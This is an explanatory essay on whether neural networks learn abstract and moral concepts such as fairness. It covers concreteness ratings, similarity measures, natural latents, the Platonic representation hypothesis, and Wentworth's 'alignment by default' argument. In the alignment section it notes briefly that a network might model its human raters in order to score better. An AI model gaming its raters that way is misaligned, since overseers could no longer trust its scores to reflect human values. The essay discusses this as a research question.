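# Whether neural networks converge on abstract and moral concepts as readily as on physical categories

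## What it means for a network to share a human concept

An artificial neural network is a computer program that learns from examples by adjusting a large set of internal numbers. Networks that learn from different data, some from photographs and some from text, often group dogs, cars and chairs in ways similar to each other and to people. Two hypotheses build on this observation. According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, other capable learners will also use most everyday human concepts. According to the Platonic representation hypothesis, networks approach one shared representation of reality as they improve. It is less clear that either hypothesis holds for concepts that don't refer to anything visible, such as number, anger or justice. Moral concepts are of particular interest in AI safety because developers want to know whether a system learns a usable concept of harm or fairness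 from ordinary data, without training aimed at it.

The concepts of dog, anger and fairness differ in how directly we can observe them. Anyone can point to a dog. Anger has outward signs, such as a raised voice, but is itself an internal state. Fairness has no characteristic appearance. An equal division of a cake may be fair, but so may an unequal one if one child has already eaten.

Psychologists, linguists and philosophers use the word "concept" differently. To give them a common reference point, 52 researchers drafted and voted on definitions of 17 terms in *What we mean when we say semantic* (Reilly, Shain and colleagues, 2024). They define a concept as a relatively stable unit of knowledge that captures what a set of objects, events or states have in common, and that lets its owner deal with new instances without learning each one. We can therefore test for a concept using new instances.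 For example, *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) says a child has learned addition if she can solve problems she has never seen. Learning comes in degrees, and the same child may fail when one of the numbers is negative.

### Two senses of "abstract"

"Abstract" can mean that a thing can't be perceived or that a word is general. *Beyond concreteness* (Bolognesi, 2025) distinguishes the two senses with examples. "Beagle", "dog" and "animal" are increasingly general, but all three cover things a person can see and touch. "Justice" is also more general than "restorative justice", but neither refers to something visible. Here, an abstract concept is one with no single perceivable referent, so justice, theory and seven qualify, but animal does not.

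Confusing a noun's abstractness with its generality can spoil an experiment on language-trained networks. Bolognesi reports that in collections of English and Italian text, mainly a noun's generality, not its abstractness, predicts how wide a range of contexts it appears in. "Beagle" is both more concrete and more specific than "justice", so if a network handles "beagle" better, either difference could be the reason.

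Researchers measure the first sense with concreteness ratings. For *Concreteness ratings for 40 thousand generally known English word lemmas*, Brysbaert, Warriner and Kuperman recruited more than 4,000 people online in 2013 to score words from 1 (abstract) to 5 (concrete), with about 25 raters for each word. They told raters that "couch" can be taught by pointing at a couch, whereas "justice" has to be explained with other words. Banana got the maximum of 5.0, while religion got 1.71, glory 1.45 and equality 1.41. The scores agree closely with an older set of ratings (a correlation of 0.92 over 3,935 shared words) and cluster toward the two ends of the scale.

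The concreteness ratings have known faults. Raters seem to think mostly of sight and touch, despite instructions to consider all the senses. "Deafening" has the same score as "equality", 1.41. "Loving" scores 1.73 and "sailing" 4.17, although, as Brysbaert and colleagues remark, many more of the raters have probably experienced loving than sailing.

Average ratings near the middle of the scale are harder to interpret because they can hide disagreement. If half the raters give a word 1 and the other half give it 5, its average is 3 even though no rater chose 3. Pollock (2017), in *Statistical and methodological problems with concreteness and other semantic variables*, examined the nouns in the list and found only a handful near the midpoint on which raters roughly agreed. Some of the disagreement comes from words with two meanings, such as "deed", which can be a property document or a heroic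 act. Pollock also checked the word lists from twelve published experiments. In all twelve, the supposedly abstract words had a high average spread of ratings (a standard deviation above 1), while in eleven the concrete words did not. So a good deal of research on concrete and abstract words has really compared words people agree about with words they don't, and a comparison of networks with people that uses such lists will have the same problem.

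### A mixed class

Abstract concepts have little in common except that they aren't concrete. In *Varieties of abstract concepts and their multiple dimensions*, Villani, Lugli and colleagues (2019) had 304 volunteers rate 425 abstract Italian nouns on 15 dimensions, including emotion, bodily sensation, age of learning and how much one needs other people's help to understand the word. Based on these ratings, the nouns fell into four clusters: philosophical and spiritual concepts (such as value), concepts of the self and social life (politeness), emotions and inner states (anger), and physical, spatial and quantitative concepts (number and sum). More abstract nouns tended to require more help from other people to understand (a correlation of 0.5).

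Other researchers cut the class up somewhat differently, but for the study of networks five kinds are worth keeping apart.

- Number and logic (seven, "if") have exact rules and little emotional content. Marina Bedny, in a dissent printed with Reilly and colleagues' definitions, points out that infants have a rough sense of quantity before they have any words.
- Emotions (anger, fear) come with bodily feeling and recognisable situations.
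- Mental states (belief, intention) are things people infer from what others do.
- Social roles (lawyer, teammate) have visible holders, though the role itself is invisible. Banks, Borghi and colleagues (2023), in *Consensus Paper*, note that words of this sort can score about as high on concreteness as silver or beret.
- Moral terms (fairness, harm) add a judgement about what people ought to do. Moral Foundations Theory, an account from psychology, treats fairness as only one of several separate moral concerns.

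A network that handles seven well has therefore shown very little about fairness.

Whether a concept counts as concrete also depends on who is learning it. People blind from birth know that red is closer to orange than to green, as Banks and colleagues report, and they must have learned this from how others talk. A language model trained only on text learns every word this way, including "dog". For such a model, "concrete" describes the experience of the people who wrote the text, so we cannot assume that the model finds abstract words harder than concrete ones, as people do.

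### Words and images as vectors

A language model splits text into pieces, usually words or parts of words, and assigns each piece a vector, which is an ordered list of numbers, often thousands of them. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adjusts them based on the surrounding text, so "fair" gets different vectors in "a fair trial" and "fair weather". An image network starts from the brightness and colour of pixels and, after a number of layers, produces a vector for the whole picture. The numbers that stand for an input are called its representation. To get a single vector for "dog", researchers can feed in the word alone, or average the vectors from many sentences that mention dogs or photographs that show them.

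A single number in the vector usually means little by itself. Freiesleben reviews attempts to find individual units in image networks that stand for individual concepts, and is not persuaded. In one network, as many as 37 units responded to aeroplanes, and in follow-up experiments, switching units off reduced performance on the affected class by only about 8% on average. Researchers can instead compare the geometry of the vectors. For example, the vector for dog should lie near the one for wolf and far from the one for table.

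Much of the evidence on moral concepts concerns base models, which are language models trained only to predict text, before their developers train them to follow instructions or express particular values. If a base model already has a concept of fairness, it learned that concept from what people wrote, without anyone setting out to teach it.

### Present, matching, used

"The model has the concept of fairness" can mean three things. It can mean that the concept is present, in that something in the model's internal activity differs between fair and unfair cases. It can mean that the concept matches the human one, so that the model classes the same cases as fair that people do, and places fairness closer to justice than to politeness if people do. Or it can mean that the model uses the concept, so that its answers and actions would change if the concept were missing.

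Evidence for one of these is weak evidence for the others. Image classifiers show that a concept can be present without matching the human one. They label ordinary photographs much as people do, yet noise invisible to a person can make them label a panda as a gibbon. Freiesleben concludes that networks learn some human concepts and some others, such as fine textures, that predict the right label but play no part in how people recognise things. On use, he holds that part of a model represents a concept only if that part becomes active when the concept applies and removing or altering it changes what the model can do with the concept. Much published work checks only the first condition. A model could rate stories about unfair bosses exactly as people do and still divide up work without regard to fairness.

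Convergence can mean agreement between a model and people (model-human convergence) or between separately trained models (model-model convergence). Only model-human convergence bears directly on whether a model shares a human concept, because two models can agree with each other and disagree with people, for instance when two image networks rely on the same sweater texture.

### The measuring tools

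Two networks' vectors can't be compared number by number, because they may differ in length and the tenth number in one doesn't correspond to the tenth in the other. For people, there are no such vectors to compare. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) therefore compares distances between items. The researcher measures how far apart each pair of items is in each system, using similarity judgements for people, and correlates the two lists of distances. The usual measure is Spearman's correlation, which depends only on the order of the distances. A value of 1 means that both systems rank the pairs identically, 0 means that the rankings are unrelated, and −1 means that one ranking is the reverse of the other.

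Two models that each correlate at 0.7 with human judgements can have no correlation with each other, because each may match a different part of those judgements. If each correlates at 0.9, the correlation between the two models must be at least 0.62.

The mutual nearest-neighbour score uses only each item's closest neighbours, not the larger distances. For each item, the researcher lists the k closest neighbours in each model and calculates the share that appear on both lists. If k is 10 and six of dog's neighbours are on both, dog scores 0.6. With 1,000 items, chance alone would give about 0.01.

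To test whether a model has a concept, researchers often train a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal activity as input and learns to distinguish, for example, descriptions of fair treatment from descriptions of unfair treatment. If the probe succeeds on new examples, the activity contains information that separates the two groups, but what that information is depends on the examples. Freiesleben describes a basketball classifier trained on pictures in which the basketballs are the only orange objects. That classifier may have learned to detect the color orange rather than basketballs. Similarly, a fairness probe may detect cheerfulness if the stories about fair treatment are also the cheerful ones.

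A probe detects only the concepts researchers choose to look for, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns features that nobody has specified in advance. An SAE is a second network that learns to reconstruct the model's activity from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at any moment. Researchers read the passages that activate a feature most strongly and then give it a name, such as "anger". The name is their interpretation, and it is open to the same wishful reading that Freiesleben criticizes in work on single units.

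Steering tests whether a model uses a concept. The researcher takes a direction that represents the concept, such as the model's average activity on angry sentences minus its average on calm ones. They add this direction to the model's activity as it runs and check whether the output becomes angrier. If it does, the direction can influence behaviour. It may still play little part when it isn't artificially added, so it is useful to also run experiments that remove it.

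All comparisons between models and people need a human ceiling, which is how well two groups of people agree on the same task. Suppose a model correlates at 0.55 with human judgements of both animals and moral terms. If two groups of people agree at 0.9 on the animals and at 0.6 on the moral terms, the model is doing poorly on the animals and about as well as anyone could expect on the moral terms.

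### Six words and fifteen distances

RSA has a weakness that matters a great deal when a list mixes concrete and abstract words. A list of three concrete words (dog, table, banana) and three abstract ones (anger, fairness, theory) has 15 pairs. Six are of the same kind, such as dog and table, and nine are mixed, such as dog and anger. Two systems could both put every mixed pair farther apart than every same-kind pair but agree about nothing else, so that the order within each set of pairs is random.

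The six same-kind pairs take ranks 1 to 6, averaging 3.5, and the nine mixed pairs take ranks 7 to 15, averaging 11. The average of all 15 ranks is 8. The gap between the groups accounts for 6 × 4.5² + 9 × 3² = 202.5 of the ranks' total squared deviation of 280. If each system orders the pairs within each group independently and at random, the expected Spearman correlation between the two systems is 202.5 / 280, or about 0.72. If one system reversed the other's order within each group, the correlation would still be about 0.45.

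These two systems need not agree on whether anger is closer to fairness or to theory, even though most people would read 0.72 as strong agreement. The nearest-neighbour score has the same problem on such a short list. With k set to 2, each word's neighbours are the other two of its kind, so the score is a perfect 1. The nearest-neighbour score works well on a long list. With 500 words of each kind and k at 10, the split raises the chance score only from about 0.01 to 0.02, while the effect on RSA does not go away as the list grows.

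A network can also learn this split from text fairly easily. In *English Abstractness / Concreteness Ratings*, Köper and Schulte im Walde used a neural network to produce concreteness scores for 3 million English words and phrases from word2vec vectors, an early word representation learned from text alone. "Pizza" scored 9.0 and "ideals" 0.08. A model can therefore get a respectable RSA score on a mixed list by knowing roughly which words name things one can touch. Computing the correlation separately for pairs of abstract words would fix this, but it requires a much longer list, because these six words include only three such pairs.

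## Theoretical reasons to expect shared concepts

Two learners can make identical predictions about the world using quite different concepts, a possibility the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made famous. So even networks that learn from the same data may organise it differently from each other and from people. The natural abstraction hypothesis and the Platonic representation hypothesis both give reasons to expect shared concepts anyway. Their standard examples are physical, such as gears, gases and colours, and their implications for fairness are less obvious.

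### The natural abstraction hypothesis

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, set out the natural abstraction hypothesis in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021). He divides it into three claims, each of which needs separate evidence.

Abstractability is the claim that, for most physical systems, very little information about the system matters far away from it. A gear contains a vast number of atoms, but we need only one number, its angle of rotation, to predict what the rest of the gearbox will do. "Far away" can also mean far away in time. If balls bounce in a box, the slightest uncertainty about their starting positions grows until we have no idea where any ball is. The number of balls, their total energy and the volume of the box stay the same, so these are all we can still know later.

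A comment under *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* describes a small early test of abstractability. Wentworth compared distant regions of a randomly connected network, each with 110 variables, and found that the information they shared had only about 3 to 10 dimensions. Since people have no concepts for parts of a random network, the test couldn't show whether this information resembles human concepts.

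Convergence is the claim that many kinds of learner find and use roughly the same summaries. A learner with limited memory can't keep everything, but it has a reason to keep a summary of the information that matters in many different places, because that information is likely to include whatever the learner cares about. Wentworth hopes that mathematicians can eventually prove some version of this, though he considers the hypothesis as a whole mainly empirical.

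Human-compatibility is the claim that the summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language. Wentworth supports it partly by pointing to the success of science, which couldn't work as it does if low-dimensional summaries were rare. The speed of a sled could depend on billions of things, but a scientist who controls about a dozen of them gets consistent results. Another argument is that small children learn a new word from a handful of examples, which they could hardly do unless they had already singled out the likely meanings.

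Both arguments are weaker for abstract concepts. As a commenter on Wentworth's post objects, the social sciences, which study concepts like fairness, haven't found many summaries as good as the sled's. People also seem to learn abstract words less easily, since Villani and colleagues' raters reported needing more help from others to learn them.

### Natural latents

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) formalizes part of the hypothesis. A latent variable, or latent, is a quantity that a learner doesn't observe directly but uses to explain what it does observe. Let X₁ and X₂ be two parts of what the learner observes. A latent Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions.

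- Mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ). The parts are independent given the latent, so someone who knows Λ learns nothing more about one part by examining the other.
- Redundancy: Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. Either part alone is enough to work out the latent. In practice this holds only approximately, and Wentworth and Lorell measure the shortfall as the uncertainty about Λ, in bits, that remains after seeing one part.

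The temperature of a gas at equilibrium meets both conditions. A thermometer gives the same reading in any sizeable region of the container, and once we know the temperature, knowing the positions of molecules in one region doesn't help us predict those in a distant one.

Adding detail to Λ makes mediation easier to satisfy but redundancy harder. Many pairs of parts have no natural latent, because any quantity detailed enough for mediation is too detailed for redundancy.

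Now suppose that two learners, Alice and Bob, have each built a model of the same environment. The theorem on translation needs three assumptions:

- Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to everything they might observe in X₁ and X₂, though they may disagree about other things.
- They divide what they observe into the same two parts.
- Each of them uses a latent that satisfies mediation.

Under these assumptions, Alice can be certain that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent Bob uses, if and only if hers also satisfies redundancy.

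By redundancy, X₁ and X₂ each contain all the information in Alice's latent, so the two parts share that information. By mediation, Bob's latent accounts for everything the two parts share, so it must contain Alice's. For the other direction, Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, since anyone who already knows X₁ learns nothing more about X₂ by looking at X₁ again. He could equally use X₂. To guarantee that Bob's latent contains hers in either case, Alice must be able to compute her latent from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

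Bob's latent is guaranteed to determine Alice's, but not the reverse, because Bob's may contain a great deal that Alice's doesn't. Each determines the other only if both are natural.

### A thousand coin flips

Suppose someone flips a coin 1,000 times without knowing its bias p, the probability that it lands heads. Let X₁ be the first 500 flips, X₂ the last 500, and p the latent variable.

Mediation holds exactly, because if we know that p is 0.6, the first 500 flips don't help us predict the rest. Redundancy holds only approximately, because an estimate of p from n flips has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For a roughly fair coin and 500 flips, this is √(0.25/500), or about 0.02. If the first half contains 310 heads, our estimate is 0.62, and the second half will most likely give an estimate between 0.56 and 0.68.

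A coin of unknown bias, flipped 1,000 times, gives a simple example of abstractability. Recording the exact order of heads and tails in the first 500 flips can take up to 500 bits. If every bias was equally likely beforehand, only three or four bits of this information help predict the next 500 flips, and the number of heads in the first 500 contains all of them.

Bob might memorise the sequence of the first 500 flips instead of thinking about bias. Alice can still recover her estimate by counting the heads in his record, but he can't rebuild the record from her estimate.

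Wentworth and Lorell work through a similar case with two batches of 1,000 flips, but ask only whether heads or tails came up more often. Someone who sees the second batch has on average 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the answer for the first, out of a possible 1 bit. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from coins so close to fair that either side might come up more often. Their theorem implies that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the answer.

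However, "mostly heads" is not a natural latent. It easily passes redundancy but fails mediation, because we would expect more heads in the second half after 310 heads in the first half than after 260, even though both count as mostly heads.

Whether redundancy holds also depends on the choice of parts. If each coin flip is a separate part, redundancy fails badly, because one flip gives almost no information about the bias. Wentworth and Lorell therefore recommend grouping many small observations into a few large parts.

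### Dog, seven and fairness

The concept "dog" meets both conditions well if X₁ and X₂ are two large groups of dogs and the latent is the general facts about dogs, such as their usual shape, their range of sizes and their habit of barking. Either group is enough to establish these facts, just as either half of the coin flips is enough to estimate the coin's bias. Once we know these facts, examining one group tells us little more about the other, unless some dogs in one group are related to dogs in the other.

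Mediation, which requires the parts to be independent given the concept, is harder to satisfy when the parts belong to one animal. Redundancy holds, because a muzzle is enough to identify a dog. But knowing that the animal is a dog doesn't make its muzzle and legs independent, because a dachshund's muzzle comes with a dachshund's legs. To get independence, we would have to add the breed to the concept, and then redundancy could fail, because a learner who hears only a bark may not know the breed.

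Choosing two groups of dogs is also somewhat circular, since somebody must already have separated the dogs from the wolves. A commenter on a blog post with the same title as the paper, *Natural Latents*, has a related worry about starting from "dogs are things" and working backwards. The commenter prefers the example of thermodynamics, where physicists first observed that heat moves things and arrived at their concepts later.

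The concept "seven" fails if the parts are the members of a group, because no single apple in a bowl of seven contains any information about how many there are. It does much better if the parts are two collections that depend on each other. If seven dinner guests each leave a coat in the hall, someone who sees only the coats can work out the number of guests. The coats reveal little else about the guests, although a very long coat suggests a tall guest.

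But this latent is the number of guests at one dinner. The general concept of seven also covers the days of the week, which no physical process connects with the guests. Learners may well agree about seven, because everyone who counts correctly gets the same answer, but the theorem doesn't explain that agreement. The agreement also doesn't imply that every learner will use every number. A commenter under *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* points out that some ancient cultures had no concept of zero.

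"Fairness" is the hardest concept to fit if the parts are events in the world. For example, one part might be how a parent divides a cake, and the other how the children react. Unfairness might explain why small slices and protests go together. But redundancy is weak, because neither part alone is enough to tell whether the division was fair. One child may have eaten already, and children also complain about fair divisions.

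The result changes if the learner is a language model and the parts are texts. If a very large library is split at random into two halves, either half is enough to establish how writers use the word "fair", including what they apply it to and how often they disagree about it. Once we know this pattern, we learn little more about how the word appears in one half by reading the other. Both conditions then hold about as well as they do for the coin.

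Only a pattern of usage, including disagreements, passes the test, not a standard for telling fair from unfair. The random split also matters. If the books in one half came from a society with different ideas about fairness, the halves would be like 500 flips each of two different coins, with no single bias to recover from both.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) start from networks instead of physics. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, they propose that networks with different objectives and different kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They treat photographs and sentences as evidence about the same events, like the shadows in Plato's allegory of the cave, which are the prisoners' only evidence of the objects casting them. To model either kind of data better, a network has to capture more about the events.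 The paper gives three reasons why this should make networks alike.

One reason to expect shared concepts is that modern networks have to do many tasks. A network that only has to tell dogs from cars can rely on fur, wheels or the presence of a road. If it must also recognise breeds, judge distances and predict movement, far fewer internal representations will work, so two networks are more likely to learn similar ones. How well this argument applies to abstract concepts depends on the tasks. Labelling photographs hardly constrains how a network represents fairness, but predicting text constrains it a good deal more because people often write about fairness.

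Another reason to expect shared concepts is network capacity. If a task has a best representation, small networks may each learn a different approximation to it, whereas large networks can approximate it closely and so become similar to each other. This assumes that there is a single best representation and that different training objectives lead networks towards it.

The last reason is simplicity. Deep networks tend towards simple solutions even when nobody penalises complicated ones, and Huh and colleagues expect this tendency to grow with size. It would counteract another effect of size, which is that a larger network can fit its data in more ways and so could differ more from other networks. If they are right, large networks will learn similar concepts, but not necessarily the ones people use. For example, "everyone gets the same" is simpler than human ideas of fairness, which allow exceptions.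 A network will learn those exceptions only if ignoring them reduces its accuracy on the training data enough.

Huh and colleagues also prove a version of their claim for an idealised world. They consider networks that learn to distinguish observations that occur close together from pairs picked at random. With enough data, the similarity between two items' vectors approaches their pointwise mutual information, apart from a constant:

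PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

Pointwise mutual information measures how much more often two things occur together than they would by chance. If a dog and a lead each appear in 1% of observations, they would appear together in 0.01% by chance. If they actually appear together in 0.1%, the ratio is 10, and the pointwise mutual information is its natural logarithm, about 2.3.

Now suppose that every event has exactly one picture and one sentence. Pictures of dogs and leads then occur together as often as the corresponding sentences do, so the image network and the text network learn the same PMI values and therefore the same geometry. Huh and colleagues checked this on real data by comparing the arrangement of colours learned from images with the one learned from text. The two were roughly the same, and both resembled how people perceive colours.

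### A sentence nobody can photograph

The proof assumes that pictures and sentences match one to one, so that neither omits anything about the event. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that real data do not match this way. Their example, which they credit to a reviewer, is the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech". It is easy to write, but it is unclear how an image could convey it.

A photograph could convey the sentence about free speech only by showing its words, for example on a placard. Photographs without words can show crowds, microphones and arrests, which have some statistical connection with free speech, but they can't show the difference between having a right to speak and merely speaking.

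Huh and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis needs refining to cover abstract concepts. They suggest that the amount of information the inputs share and the capacity of each model limit how similar two representations can become. In a preliminary test, the representations of language and vision models were more similar when the captions described the images in more detail.

This limit applies to models with different kinds of input. Two language models can both learn about free speech from what people have written, so they can form similar concepts of it even though it can't be photographed.

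### Objections and replies

The natural latent theorem concerns information, not the form it takes. *Toward a Unified Mathematics of Concepts* (2026) argues that information theory can specify what a representation preserves, but largely not how it is organised. An encrypted book contains everything in the original, yet nobody without the key can read it. Similarly, Alice's latent could be a function of Bob's that is hard to decode, and a linear probe would then fail to find it. The Platonic hypothesis is less open to this objection because it concerns geometry directly.

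The theorem also depends on how we divide the observations. Suppose the two halves of the coin flips contain 310 and 300 heads. We can record these counts as a sum, 610, and a difference, 10, without losing any information. But we can learn almost nothing about the bias from the difference, so the bias is no longer recoverable from each part. The two numbers now share a useless concept instead, which is that both are even, because the sum and difference of two whole numbers are always both even or both odd.

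A defender can reply that the world has a preferred division into separate places and times, which sums and differences mix up. This is a reasonable reply for dogs and gears, although physicists often describe two bodies by their centre of mass and their separation, which also mixes places. The reply is harder to make for fairness, because the evidence about fairness has no obvious division into parts. The division also doesn't determine the scale. A gear's rotation matters across the room but not in another galaxy, so someone has to choose what distance counts as far away.

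A different objection is that concepts depend on what a learner wants. *Towards a Mathematical Theory of Abstraction* (2021) holds that an abstraction is good or bad only relative to the questions it is used to answer. A commenter under Wentworth's post gives the example of traditional Polynesian navigators, who picture a third island and track its position against the stars as they sail. Some anthropologists thought this island was an emergency refuge, although it is sometimes imaginary. The navigators and anthropologists had trouble understanding each other's concepts even though they had the same kind of brain and sailed the same sea.

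Wentworth replies that goals affect which abstractions a learner uses but not which ones are available. An alien with no interest in the Earth's surface may never form the concept of a tree, but Wentworth doesn't expect there to be a continuous range of almost-tree concepts it could form instead. He compares this to sorting points on a graph into clusters. One method may find six clusters and another only two, and their boundaries will differ slightly, but the methods won't produce every possible grouping in between.

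The reply works best for categories with clear gaps between them, such as dogs and cats, and fairness may not have such gaps. Equal shares, shares according to effort and shares according to need might each be a distinct abstraction that any learner could find, but everyday judgements of fairness weigh them against one another, and the weights can vary continuously. Another commenter adds that when even the best summary is too large to keep, a learner has to discard part of it, and which part it should discard does depend on its goals.

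Learners also start with different assumptions, or priors, but most of these differences stop mattering when there is plenty of data about the same things. Language models trained on a large amount of text should therefore learn similar patterns in how people use "fair". But if the writers disagree about how much effort and need should count towards fairness, the models may still give them different importance, however much text they are trained on.

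*Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats a set of concepts as a way of splitting experience into parts, and counts a split as natural if describing the parts separately involves little repetition. On this account, peoples who have never met can arrive at similar concepts for stable regularities, but the boundaries still shift as explanations improve, and some concepts split or merge.

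When networks converge on human concepts, the cause may be human influence rather than the structure of nature. A network that predicts English captions has to learn the categories of English speakers, whether or not a learner without human data would find them. Huh and colleagues mention the related problem that researchers often set out to build systems that reason like people, which could make networks more human-like even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

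Some critics accept that networks are becoming more alike but reject the Platonic explanation. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) argues that representations can't converge to a probability distribution over events, because a distribution isn't a representation. This objection is partly about wording, since Huh and colleagues also write of converging to a representation of the distribution, and they propose a specific one, the table of pointwise mutual information (PMI) values. However, that table covers only pairs of events, so it is far from a complete model of reality.

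*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a deeper difficulty, which philosophers call the disjunction problem. Suppose part of a network responds to dogs and also to foxes at dusk. It could represent dogs and sometimes mistake foxes for them, or it could represent "dog or fox at dusk" and make no mistakes. Comparing it with a second network won't settle this, because the second may respond to exactly the same things. Similarly, two language models might match perfectly on "fair" while both represent only what people call fair. The paper recommends looking at how a system uses a representation in its tasks. It also cites *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), which questions on statistical grounds whether the measured convergence is as strong as it appears.

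### Predictions for abstract concepts

The natural latent account predicts that agreement will depend on how many separate sources of evidence reveal a concept, not on how concrete it is. Anger shows in a person's face, voice and later behaviour, so learners should agree on it fairly well. They should agree similarly well on social roles such as lawyer, which leave traces in documents, clothing and other people's behaviour. Models that learn from the same mixture of texts should agree well on fairness, but models whose texts come from communities with different standards should agree less. Whether human values as a whole form a natural abstraction is a separate dispute. The account makes no firm prediction about the number seven, though there are good reasons outside it to expect agreement.

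People and institutions can also make an otherwise arbitrary concept worth learning by acting on it. If courts and employers act on a particular idea of fairness, anyone trying to predict their decisions needs to learn that idea, even if they have no interest in being fair.

The theorem applies more directly to convergence between models than to convergence between models and people. It requires two models to assign the same probabilities to the same text, and good language models come close to this. People learn what fairness is partly from being treated unfairly, not from predicting billions of web pages. A language model can learn about unfair treatment only from written accounts of it.

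If the Platonic hypothesis is right, language models should agree more about justice and belief as they get larger, much as they do about dogs. Agreement between language models and image models should lag on those concepts because photographs contain less of the relevant information. The lag should shrink if the photographs include a lot of writing.

If networks absorb their categories from human writing, language models should also agree about fairness, and they should agree most where the writers do. The natural latent account makes nearly the same prediction for models that learn only from text. Distinguishing the two accounts would require a learner trained on data that people didn't write, such as one that has to divide resources with others in a simulated world. The test would be whether it develops a concept we would recognise as fairness.

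## The dispute over whether human values are a natural abstraction

Researchers who accept that "dog" and "tree" are natural abstractions still disagree about whether human values are. The answer matters for AI alignment, the attempt to build AI systems that pursue what people want. If a network learns human values from ordinary data, its developers might only have to direct it towards a concept it already has. In *Alignment By Default* (2020), Wentworth described how this could happen.

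### From trees to values

A model can predict people's behavior accurately without providing a usable concept of their values. A computer simulation of every molecule in a group of people would predict everything they do, so in a sense it would contain all there is to know about their values, but we couldn't point to any part of it as those values. Similarly, we couldn't point to the trees in a molecular simulation of a forest.

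Some image networks seem to have a usable concept of trees, represented by a single unit or a direction in their activity. Wentworth explains this by saying that "tree" is a natural abstraction. When a commenter asked whether the unit in his example responds to trees or merely to green things, he conceded that the real concept might be harder to locate. He thinks "human" is also a natural abstraction. He argues that values are a property of humans, as a branching pattern is a property of a tree, so a network that models people well should also represent what they value. He gave about a 70% chance that a broad class of networks trained for prediction would end up with a simple representation of human values.

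The rest of the argument concerns further training, in which developers reward the network using ratings or other data about what people want. Such data are always an imperfect stand-in for what people value. A network that already has a concept of human values can score well by using it. It could score even better by modelling how the raters produce their ratings, but it may never discover this if the data are noisy enough. The data must still be accurate enough to single out human values, and Wentworth admits that there may be no data that meet both requirements. He gave this step a 10–20% chance of success, assuming that the network has the concept.

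Multiplying the probabilities of the two steps gives 7–14%, and he put the whole path at about 10% in the short term. His long-term figure was perhaps half that, because the first aligned system would have to design aligned successors, and nobody could be sure it was aligned. Most of his doubt was about the second step. Even if every network learned a simple concept of human values, his estimates would imply only a 10–20% chance of success.

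### Values and the things people value

In a later comment under *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth narrowed his claim. He is fairly confident that the inputs to human values (the things people care about, such as trees, cars and other people) are natural abstractions. He is much less confident about human values themselves, which vary more between cultures than ideas about what counts as a tree. He said that practically everyone he had talked to had missed this distinction, which is understandable because the post applied the 70% to human values, not their inputs.

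Suppose a 16-year-old wants to leave school to look after her grandmother. People care about her welfare, her liberty and her loyalty to her family, and an observer can learn a good deal about each. Say that staying at school scores +3 for welfare, −2 for liberty and −2 for loyalty, compared with leaving. A community that weights these at 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 gets a total of 1.8 − 0.4 − 0.4 = 1.0, so it wants her to stay. A community that weights them at 0.3, 0.35 and 0.35 gets 0.9 − 0.7 − 0.7 = −0.5 and would let her leave.

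The two communities may agree on every fact about the girl, including how much she would benefit from school. A network could learn the concepts "welfare", "liberty" and "loyalty" perfectly and still be unable to determine what should be done according to "human values", because the answer depends on whose weighting of these concepts it uses.

A weighted sum is a simplification. Wentworth doubts that human values amount to a single score, and he considers what kind of thing they are to be a major unsolved problem. But if his narrower claim is right, networks should share the ingredients of our moral judgements more reliably than they share our verdicts.

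### Learning from a few examples

Wentworth's quick test for a natural abstraction is whether people can usually grasp the concept from a few examples, without a formal definition. Someone who sees five pictures of trees, for example, can pick out the trees in a new set. He thinks human values obviously pass the test. Evolutionary fitness is less clear, since people usually misunderstand it until they see the definition.

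A commenter objected that people can also easily imagine a voting system that meets a short list of reasonable conditions, although the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no system can meet them all. Wentworth agreed that we can have a concept of something impossible, but replied that we should never see evidence of it in the world. Human values may be such a concept, since each of our moral judgements could be clear even though no consistent set of values fits them all.

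The test also relies on people to judge a human concept. Two people who understand each other's examples have similar brains, so their success mainly shows that the concept is easy for humans. Giving a few examples to a network would be more informative. Even then, the network couldn't work out from five stories about kindness to children whether the 16-year-old should leave school.

### Cooperation without kindness

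Another reason to expect shared values is that groups of agents face similar problems wherever they live. They can help or harm each other, and they need to know whom to trust. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute sets out this argument in *Niceness is unnatural* (Soares, 2022) before rejecting it. Minds that grow up among others, and do better when they treat them well, may commonly come to care about them. In support of this, he notes that people can often tell when someone wants to make deals with them but doesn't care about them, and that sociopathy hasn't spread to the whole human population.

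Soares replies that an agent could get the benefits of kindness in other ways, such as building a reputation for honesty, making its thinking easy for others to inspect, or merging with its allies. This is a good objection to the idea that compassion is inevitable, but a weaker one to shared values in general, because people also value honesty.

Even agents that adopt some of each other's goals must settle many questions, such as how long to be patient, what counts as cheating and how to deal with those who exploit them. Soares thinks human kindness depends on particular answers, which came from the circumstances of our evolution and the way our brains work. Different answers could produce something we wouldn't recognise as kindness.

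A concept can be natural even if the thing it describes could easily have turned out differently. Wentworth points out that trees, like human values, are messy products of evolution. A tree's branches are partly random, yet each species has a fairly simple and stable distribution of branch lengths and angles. He claims that people's notion of human values similarly summarises a messy reality, not that evolution had to produce those values. The comparison supports him if human communities are like trees of one species, but if they are more like different species, a network will find several patterns.

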